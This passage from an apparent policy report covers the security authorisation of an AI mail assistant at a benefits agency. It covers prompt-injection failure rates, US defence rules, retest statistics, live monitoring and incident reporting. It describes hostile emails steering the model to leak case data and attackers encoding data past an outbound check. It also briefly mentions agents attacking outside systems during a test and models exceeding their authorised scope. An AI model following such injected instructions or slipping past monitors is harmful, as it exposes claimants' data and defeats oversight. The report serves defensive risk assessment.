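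The trial period could also provide evidence about real attacks. Engineers could give the assistant a dummy forwarding tool that records each request and sends nothing. Over three months, the first event tree predicts fewer than one attempt to send case data out (about 1.8 a year), and the adaptive one predicts about 11 (45 a year). Seeing few or no attempts would be encouraging, but it would provide little evidence of what attackers would do once forwarding worked, because attackers who never receive any data have nothing to learn from.

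Conditions reduce the risk only if somebody checks that staff keep to them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system once it was deployed. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Even so, an authorising official should ask who will monitor the system before relying on conditions that need monitoring.

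### Changing rules for US defence systems

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as a response to a framework that, it said, relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten principles include automation, reuse of assessments, and a focus on "critical controls", the controls that matter most to security.

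Much of the Risk Management Framework remains in practice, although MeriTalk reported that the Construct replaces it. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, matches the new phases to the seven NIST steps and places authorisation in the onboard phase. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (November 2025) still lists the instruction that contains the old framework. An official therefore still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

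In the onboard phase, the team that defends the network also reviews the system, checking the critical controls and connecting it either fully or partly. A partial connection comes with isolation and further review, and would suit a system like the mail assistant with its forwarding tool off. Once the system is running, a watch officer can disconnect it if the risk becomes high. The chart calls for penetration tests of high-risk systems, but neither it nor the announcement gives a failure rate that a system must meet.

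The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) also requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks and model tampering, and set standards for testing and monitoring.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the Department of Defense acquires, with rules for the contractors who build or host it. The rules must be proportionate to the risk, and the department must weigh the security benefit against the burden of slowing AI down. This resembles ALARP, except that ALARP allows a precaution to be left out only if its burden is *grossly* disproportionate to its benefit. Section 1513 doesn't set that threshold, so it could justify leaving out a precaution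 that ALARP would require.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to setting a future pass mark. It sets up a team to write a standard assessment framework for AI models, including performance standards, test procedures and levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use. The department must then apply the framework to every major AI system, defined as a deployed system with at least 500 users a year whose compromise would do serious harm, or that affects an information system of that kind.

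| Section | Duty | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Develop and implement the AI cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on the security framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

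It is uncertain whether the department met the 2026 dates, because the reports and briefings go to congressional committees and the law does not require the department to publish them. The indirect evidence is mixed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains that a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 ties AI tools for developing the department's proprietary software to the 2025 tailoring guide. The guide was therefore binding for at least that use, although DoD had issued it as best practice.

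Staffing gives reason to doubt the later dates. The section 1533 team must be led by the department's chief AI officer, whose responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

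Section 1513 tells the department to build its contractor rules on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. In July 2026 the department suspended that scheme's second phase, which would have required independent assessments of many contractors from November, as Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) explains. Contractors still have to meet the security requirements and assess themselves. An official who relies on a contractor's own assessment should treat it as weaker evidence than an independent one.

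### FedRAMP and other countries

The benefits agency is a civilian body, so the defence act's rules do not cover its assistant. If the agency rents the model as a cloud service, it will probably deal with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which gives each cloud service a standard security assessment that many agencies can reuse. A newer version, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with machine-readable documents and automated checks.

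In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising conversational AI services for federal staff. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and a guarantee that the vendor would not train its models on agency data. These requirements protect accounts and stored data but do not measure how often a hostile email can take control of a model. An agency can inherit FedRAMP's findings about the vendor's servers and still need its own attack tests. DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorisation alone only for public information and requires further controls for sensitive data.

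Other countries also let the organisation set the limit. Australia's process is the closest to the US one. Under its Information Security Manual, an authorising officer accepts the remaining security risk and grants an authorisation to operate. Canadian departments authorise systems in a similar way. Before using a system to make or support administrative decisions about people, they must also complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

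In 2023, the UK's Ministry of Defence began to replace formal accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes the people who own a capability responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. This removes the single moment of approval, but the owner still has to decide how much risk to accept. None of these general processes sets a maximum attack success rate for AI.

### Whether authorisation is slow paperwork

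In *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) argues that the ATO process delays useful software without making it secure. She traces the problem largely to incentives. Officials can get the blame for a breach in a system they approved, but nobody holds them responsible for a delay, so their safest choice is to refuse, postpone or ask for more documents. Some officials oversee hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so a package that looks familiar passes more easily, whether or not the system is secure. Assessors who do not understand the technology complete checklists without finding the risks, which Carroll calls "compliance theater".

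Her evidence is mostly interviews, documents and a hypothetical drone project. She looked for baseline figures on how long authorisation takes and found none. One security firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded times of up to 36 months, but those projects may not be typical. Her most serious example is a former intelligence officer's belief that civilians died because software fixes were waiting for approval, but this is one person's account.

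Her explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that cutting attack tests would save little time. By her account, new suppliers can lose months before the formal process starts, looking for an official with the right authority and trying to learn what that official wants. The main attack test in the mail assistant's robustness statement took two weeks. If the agency published its limit of 0.1 disclosures a year and its assumptions about attackers, a vendor would know what to aim for before it signed a contract. Carroll similarly proposes that officials publish the critical controls, then replace the rest of the checklist with continuous attacks by automated AI testers.

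Carroll would also let an ATO from one part of the military count across all of it for certain classes of system. This is harder to defend for models with tools. As she explains, an authorisation covers the software and the people and procedures around it, and a failure rate can change with any of them. Reusing the assessment of the vendor's servers would be safer than reusing the attack results. She rejects skipping assessment before use, because a financial penalty cannot undo a leak of sensitive data.

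Congress has tried to change the incentives through section 1521 of the same defence act. Carroll describes mandatory timelines across the department, with appeals and written reasons for delay, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) quotes the timelines as applying to cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. On that reading, the timelines would not cover a model running on a drone. A deadline discourages officials from delaying but does not help them decide what risk to accept, so it could lead to hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals.

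The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has set up a team that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. The team could presumably waive a risk limit that a military organisation had set for itself, so such a limit protects people only while senior leaders support it.

### Whether the numbers give false precision

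The opposite complaint is that a failure rate makes a guess look like a measurement. In a real package, the number of attacks a year would often be an expert's guess, and an official who sees 0.09 beside a limit of 0.1 may feel more confident than the evidence justifies. The owner may also be tempted to look for assumptions that meet the limit. Assuming 100 attacks a year instead of 200 would halve every estimate in the table, and the adaptive estimate with both changes would fall from 0.225 to 0.11, just above the limit.

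Ratings in words depend on the same guesses as numerical ones and make them harder to find, as when NIST's procedure for attacks rated both event trees Low. An assessor who sees a figure of 100 attacks can at least ask where it came from.

The worked decision can also be made with much less precise figures. The unchanged assistant exceeds the limit by a factor of 45 against adaptive attackers, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. With retraining and the allow-list, it exceeds the limit by a factor of only 2.25, which is well within the likely error. The official should treat that result as inconclusive and ask for another safeguard or better evidence. When nobody can estimate the number of attacks to within a factor of 100, a yearly limit is of little use, and restricting what the system can do is better.

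A decision can also rest on observed behaviour, without any estimate of yearly harm. If a developer's internal tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the developer could cancel the public release on that evidence alone. However, it would be deciding about its own product, whereas an authorisation requires the official to be separate from the owner.

A developer that releases a model to the public also has fewer ways to attach conditions than the benefits agency, because it cannot know every tool that customers will connect to the model. An agency knows which tools its system will use, so it could reasonably authorise a model with the same fault in a system that reads only public documents and cannot send anything. The same test result would be a good reason to refuse a mail assistant that can open every case and forward the contents.

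## Keeping the authorisation valid

The evidence for the mail assistant comes from two weeks in November 2026, when ten teams attacked version 3.1. The official's decision has to remain valid until the end of May 2027, and in that time the vendor, the agency's engineers and the attackers may all change something.

### What makes evidence stale

A robustness claim stops applying when any of its elements changes. At the benefits agency, this could happen in at least five ways:

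| Change | Example | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Engineers retrain the model to ignore hidden instructions | The failure rate, for every task the model does |
| Silent update | The vendor puts a cheaper model behind the same product name | The failure rate, without anyone at the agency knowing |
| New instructions or tool | An engineer rewrites the standing instructions, or adds a calendar | The failure rate and, for a new tool, the list of routes by which data can leave |
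| New data | The agency starts to accept mail in French, or adds medical reports to case files | The input set, or the estimate of harm |
| New attack | A researcher publishes an email that works on the vendor's model | The assumptions about what attackers know |

A new attack makes the evidence out of date even though the system has not changed, so the agency will not find this problem in the records of its own changes. It therefore needs to assign someone to follow published attacks and add them to the tests.

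NIST's January 2026 overlay outline covers changes inside the system. Under control CM-2, NIST includes the model's configuration, software and data pipeline in the baseline, the recorded state against which staff compare later versions. Under CM-4 (impact analyses), it warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so it extends the analysis to the machine-learning libraries and other software around the model. Under RA-5 (vulnerability scanning), it proposes scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

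CM-4 and RA-5 are hard to apply together. If a minor change can have a large effect, staff cannot tell from a change's size whether it is significant enough to require a scan. A scan for software flaws also would not show that the model now follows instructions in hostile emails more often. NIST wrote the outline for predictive models, but its warning about minor changes applies at least as strongly to the mail assistant, whose standing instructions are sentences that an engineer can edit in a minute. One added sentence made a large difference in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

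A model that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to test. DoD treats when to stop the learning as an operational risk decision, and advises organisations to define the conditions for retraining before the system goes into use.

### Sorting changes into three groups

The mail assistant's present ATO stops it after any change to the model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions until the official has reviewed the change. That suits a six-month trial. In a longer authorisation it would interrupt the service for trivial edits, and staff might stop reporting them. The official could instead approve a rule in advance that sorts changes into three groups. For each change, staff would ask these questions in order:

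1. Does the change give the assistant new data, tools, recipients or kinds of sender, or break a term of the ATO? If so, it goes back to the authorising official.
2. If not, could it alter what the model or a filter does with an email? If so, the agency retests. The change goes to the official if the new version fails to support the robustness claim.
3. If neither applies, staff record the change and carry on.

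A new layout for the caseworkers' queue or a reduction in the number of case files the assistant may open only needs to be recorded. An edited instruction, a new filter setting, an updated machine-learning library or a newly published attack requires a retest. Staff should also retest when they cannot tell whether a change affects the model's behaviour. A confirmed disclosure goes to the official even if nothing has changed.

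The owner has a reason to put changes in the lightest group, so the assessor should check a sample of the changes that staff only recorded. Staff should also compare each new version with the one the official authorised, not with the previous version. If four updates each raised the failure rate by a fifth, the rate would rise from 3% to 6.2%, although no single increase would look alarming.

This rule is consistent with DoD's guide, under which a new model typically needs no new authorisation unless the risk posture changes. However, an owner often cannot know whether a new model has changed the risk until someone has attacked it. The owner should therefore retest the model before concluding that it needs no new authorisation.

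### A vendor's model upgrade

Suppose the vendor announces in February 2027 that it will replace the mail assistant's model in 30 days. The new model adds no new tools or data, so the sorting rule requires the agency to retest. Under the current ATO, the official must also review the change before the assistant can use the new model.

The agency keeps the old model running while its testers attack the new one on the full copy of the system. They scan the surrounding software, which DoD expects whenever an organisation adds a model. They repeat the 50 prepared scenarios with the safeguards off and on, and send 5,000 ordinary emails to see how many the filters wrongly hold back. They also hire new teams to attack the new model, because the prepared scenarios date from the old model and the new one may have different weaknesses.

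With the safeguards off, 27 of the 600 prepared attacks succeed (4.5%), compared with 18 (3.0%) before. Allowing for the clustering of successes in a few scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.1 percentage points to a rise of 5.1. An owner could truthfully report "no statistically significant change", but the result is also consistent with a rate that has more than doubled.

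The official can still approve the upgrade on the present terms. The forwarding tool is off, and software removes links from the summaries, whichever model wrote them. These safeguards do not depend on the model's failure rate, so the evidence for them still holds after the upgrade. If the official had turned forwarding on because the old model's failure rate was low enough, the upgrade would have removed the main reason for that decision. An agency that expects frequent upgrades therefore has a practical reason to rely on permissions wherever it can.

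The upgrade delays any decision to turn forwarding on, because the count of attempts recorded by the dummy forwarding tool has to restart.

### How large a rise a retest can detect

To compare two versions, testers choose how often they will accept a false alarm and how often they want to catch a real change. A common choice is a 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm in one comparison in 20 when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which catches a real change of the stated size four times in five. The number of independent runs needed for each version is then roughly

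*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old failure rate and *p*₂ the new one. For a rise from 3% to 6%, this is 7.84 × 0.0855/0.0009, or about 745. But the agency's 600 runs gave only as much information as 216 independent ones. If the new tests cluster in the same way, the agency needs about 2,070 runs per version. At 12 runs each, that means about 173 scenarios instead of 50.

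| Rise from 3% to | Independent runs per version | Runs with clustering | Chance that 600 clustered runs detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 745 | 2,070 | 33% |
| 9% | 240 | 670 | 75% |
| 12% | 130 | 360 | 95% |

The existing suite would probably catch a fourfold rise but would miss a doubling about two times in three. Testing only for a rise takes about a fifth fewer runs. Using the same scenarios on both versions also helps if those that succeed on one tend to succeed on the other.

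Tests with teams of attackers have even less power. The agency hired ten teams, but it would need about 59 for each version to detect a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of teams that succeed.

Finding no significant difference should therefore not count as a pass. It is safer to require the new version's results to support the robustness claim by themselves, with an upper limit no higher than the one the official accepted. Running fewer attacks then makes approval harder because it gives a higher upper limit, whereas in a test for differences it makes the owner less likely to find a problem.

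### What live monitoring can show

Testing before deployment cannot cover everything that happens in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) draw on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. They found that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring but have few validated methods or standards for it. The document is a catalogue of problems, so an agency cannot use it as a procedure.

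For the mail assistant, four kinds of signal are available, and each can miss a successful attack.

#### Blocked attempts

Each time the outbound check stops case data, staff learn that an email got past the inbound filter and that the model followed the instructions in it. If the check misses 10% of attempts, nine blocked attempts suggest that about one other got through. This calculation fails when an attacker finds an encoding that the check cannot read. The log then shows fewer blocked attempts while more data leaves, so a quiet month could mean either that there were few attempts or that the check missed them.

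Staff should read every blocked email and add it to the test set. Failed attempts also matter because, according to the overlay outline, an attacker can use the system's response to refine the next one.

#### Confirmed failures

A disclosure may go unnoticed because the email goes to an address that resembles a clinic's, the summary reads normally, and the claimant never finds out. Suppose the unchanged assistant had run for six months with forwarding on, at the adaptive estimate of 4.5 disclosures a year. The chance of no disclosures would be e^−2.25, or 11%. If staff noticed only one disclosure in five, the chance that they noticed none would be 64%.

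A clean record would also have to last 30 years to show, at 95% confidence, that the system meets the agency's limit of 0.1 disclosures a year, even if the agency noticed every disclosure.

#### Planted test emails

Staff can send hostile emails about invented claimants through the live system and check whether the dummy forwarding tool records an attempt to send the claimants' data. The six weak scenarios are the most useful for this because attacks in them succeeded 25% of the time. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% takes only about 55 runs per version, so staff could detect one in about six weeks by inserting ten of these emails a week behind the inbound filter. They would learn nothing about attacks outside those six scenarios.

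Asking the system the same harmless questions every night can help reveal an update that the vendor did not announce. Staff first need to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If the answers suddenly differ by more than that, staff can ask the vendor what changed.

Rao and colleagues identify deceptive behaviour as a barrier specific to security monitoring, so planted emails need to be disguised in the same way as the emails in the pre-deployment tests.

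#### Drift measures

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in the model's performance. The agency can compare this month's mail with the test emails by language, length and type of attachment. This should show, for example, whether many more claimants now send photographs of documents. It will not reveal attackers, because they send too few emails to noticeably change the averages. If 5,000 emails arrive every day, 200 attacks a year amount to about one email in 9,000.

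Measuring a decline in performance is harder because it requires knowing the right answers. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. The agency, for example, would learn that a payslip was forged only if an investigator later proved it. Workshop participants also wanted organisations to set baselines and thresholds that trigger a review. Without them, staff may see an odd result and have no rule for what to do next.

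#### The costs of monitoring

The logs contain claimants' details, so the agency must protect them as it does other case data. The vendor holds the records of the model's service, while the agency holds the mail and database logs. The contract should therefore give the agency access to the vendor's records before an incident occurs. DoD warns that an attacker may send large numbers of queries to make monitoring more expensive.

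In some cases, DoD lets an authorising official accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored, with a written justification in the POA&M and an exception to policy. Leaving the mail assistant unmonitored would be hard to defend, because its ATO depends on conditions that somebody has to check.

### Continuous authorisation

DoD's version of an authorisation without a fixed expiry date is the continuous ATO (cATO). A system must have three competencies to qualify. DoD's AI guide lists two of them, continuous monitoring and active cyber defence (the ability to respond to threats as they occur). The third, from the department's 2022 memorandum on cATO, is a secure software supply chain, in which developers build and release the software through an approved and controlled process.

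In May 2024 the department published criteria for judging cATOs in DevSecOps, a way of working in which developers, security staff and operators share one largely automated process. According to the AI guide of July 2025, the department will define requirements and criteria for AI systems too. It is unclear whether it has published them since, so an owner should ask the chief information officer's staff before planning on a cATO for an AI system.

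The case for continuous authorisation is strong when vendors replace models every few months, because a yearly test will usually describe a model that is no longer running. But continuous authorisation relies on signals that staff can collect automatically. Software can check every hour that a server has its patches and that the assistant's permissions match the security plan, but it can't measure that often how frequently a skilled attacker would succeed. A dashboard could therefore show every control as satisfied while the failure rate doubled. The department's newer Construct, in which a watch officer can disconnect a risky system, has the same weakness, because someone must first notice the risk.

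A continuous authorisation for the mail assistant would need scheduled attack tests as well as automatic checks. The agency might plant test emails weekly, run the prepared scenarios after every change that could affect behaviour, and hire new teams twice a year. Until the agency has done this for a while and the official has seen the results, an expiry date is the safer choice.

Congress may add pressure to move faster. The cyber subcommittee's May 2026 text for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the department aim to deploy AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would also require adversarial testing and a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. A two-week attack test would fit into 30 days only if the department had already hired the testers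 and prepared a copy of the system.

### Incident reports as evidence

Reports from other organisations can partly make up for the agency's short record. One agency needs 30 years without a disclosure to support a limit of 0.1 disclosures a year, but 30 agencies could provide the same evidence in one year. This works only if their systems and attackers are similar and they notice and report every disclosure. A single report can also trigger a retest, because an attack on one agency's assistant may work on all the others.

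Reports are much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed. Ten reported disclosures could come from 100 attacks or 100,000, because reports seldom include the attacks that failed. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria, that current efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage, and that organisations have little incentive to report. Some workshop participants did not know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw.

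Section 1501 of the House bill would create a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. An incident would be an event in which an AI system does one of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- performs its mission much less well or less reliably, in real use or a realistic test
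- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The second item would cover agents that attack outside systems during a test, as happened in 2026. The last item would cover near misses, such as case data that only the outbound check stopped. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disclosures and show which safeguards are failing.

The department would have to require prompt reports and sort them by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the owner would need a corrective action plan, and the department would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before the system could stay in use. That confirmation would not necessarily show that the fixes work. The designated official could coordinate retesting as one response, but the text does not require it in every case. People who report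 in good faith would be protected from retaliation, and the programme would need a way to obtain logs and model information quickly.

The programme was not yet law in late July 2026. The House passed its version of the bill, including the programme, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not begun debate, because a vote to start it had failed 50 to 46 eight days earlier. Both chambers still had to agree on a single text, so the details may differ from the May draft. The Senate committee's version would also standardise the Risk Management Framework process across the military services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. An owner should check whether Congress has enacted the programme before citing it as a duty.

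The benefits agency would be outside the programme because it is a civilian body, but it could use the same definitions in its own contracts. The most useful contract term would require the vendor to tell the agency promptly when an attack succeeds against another customer using the same model. The agency could then test that attack on its own system before somebody else tries it.
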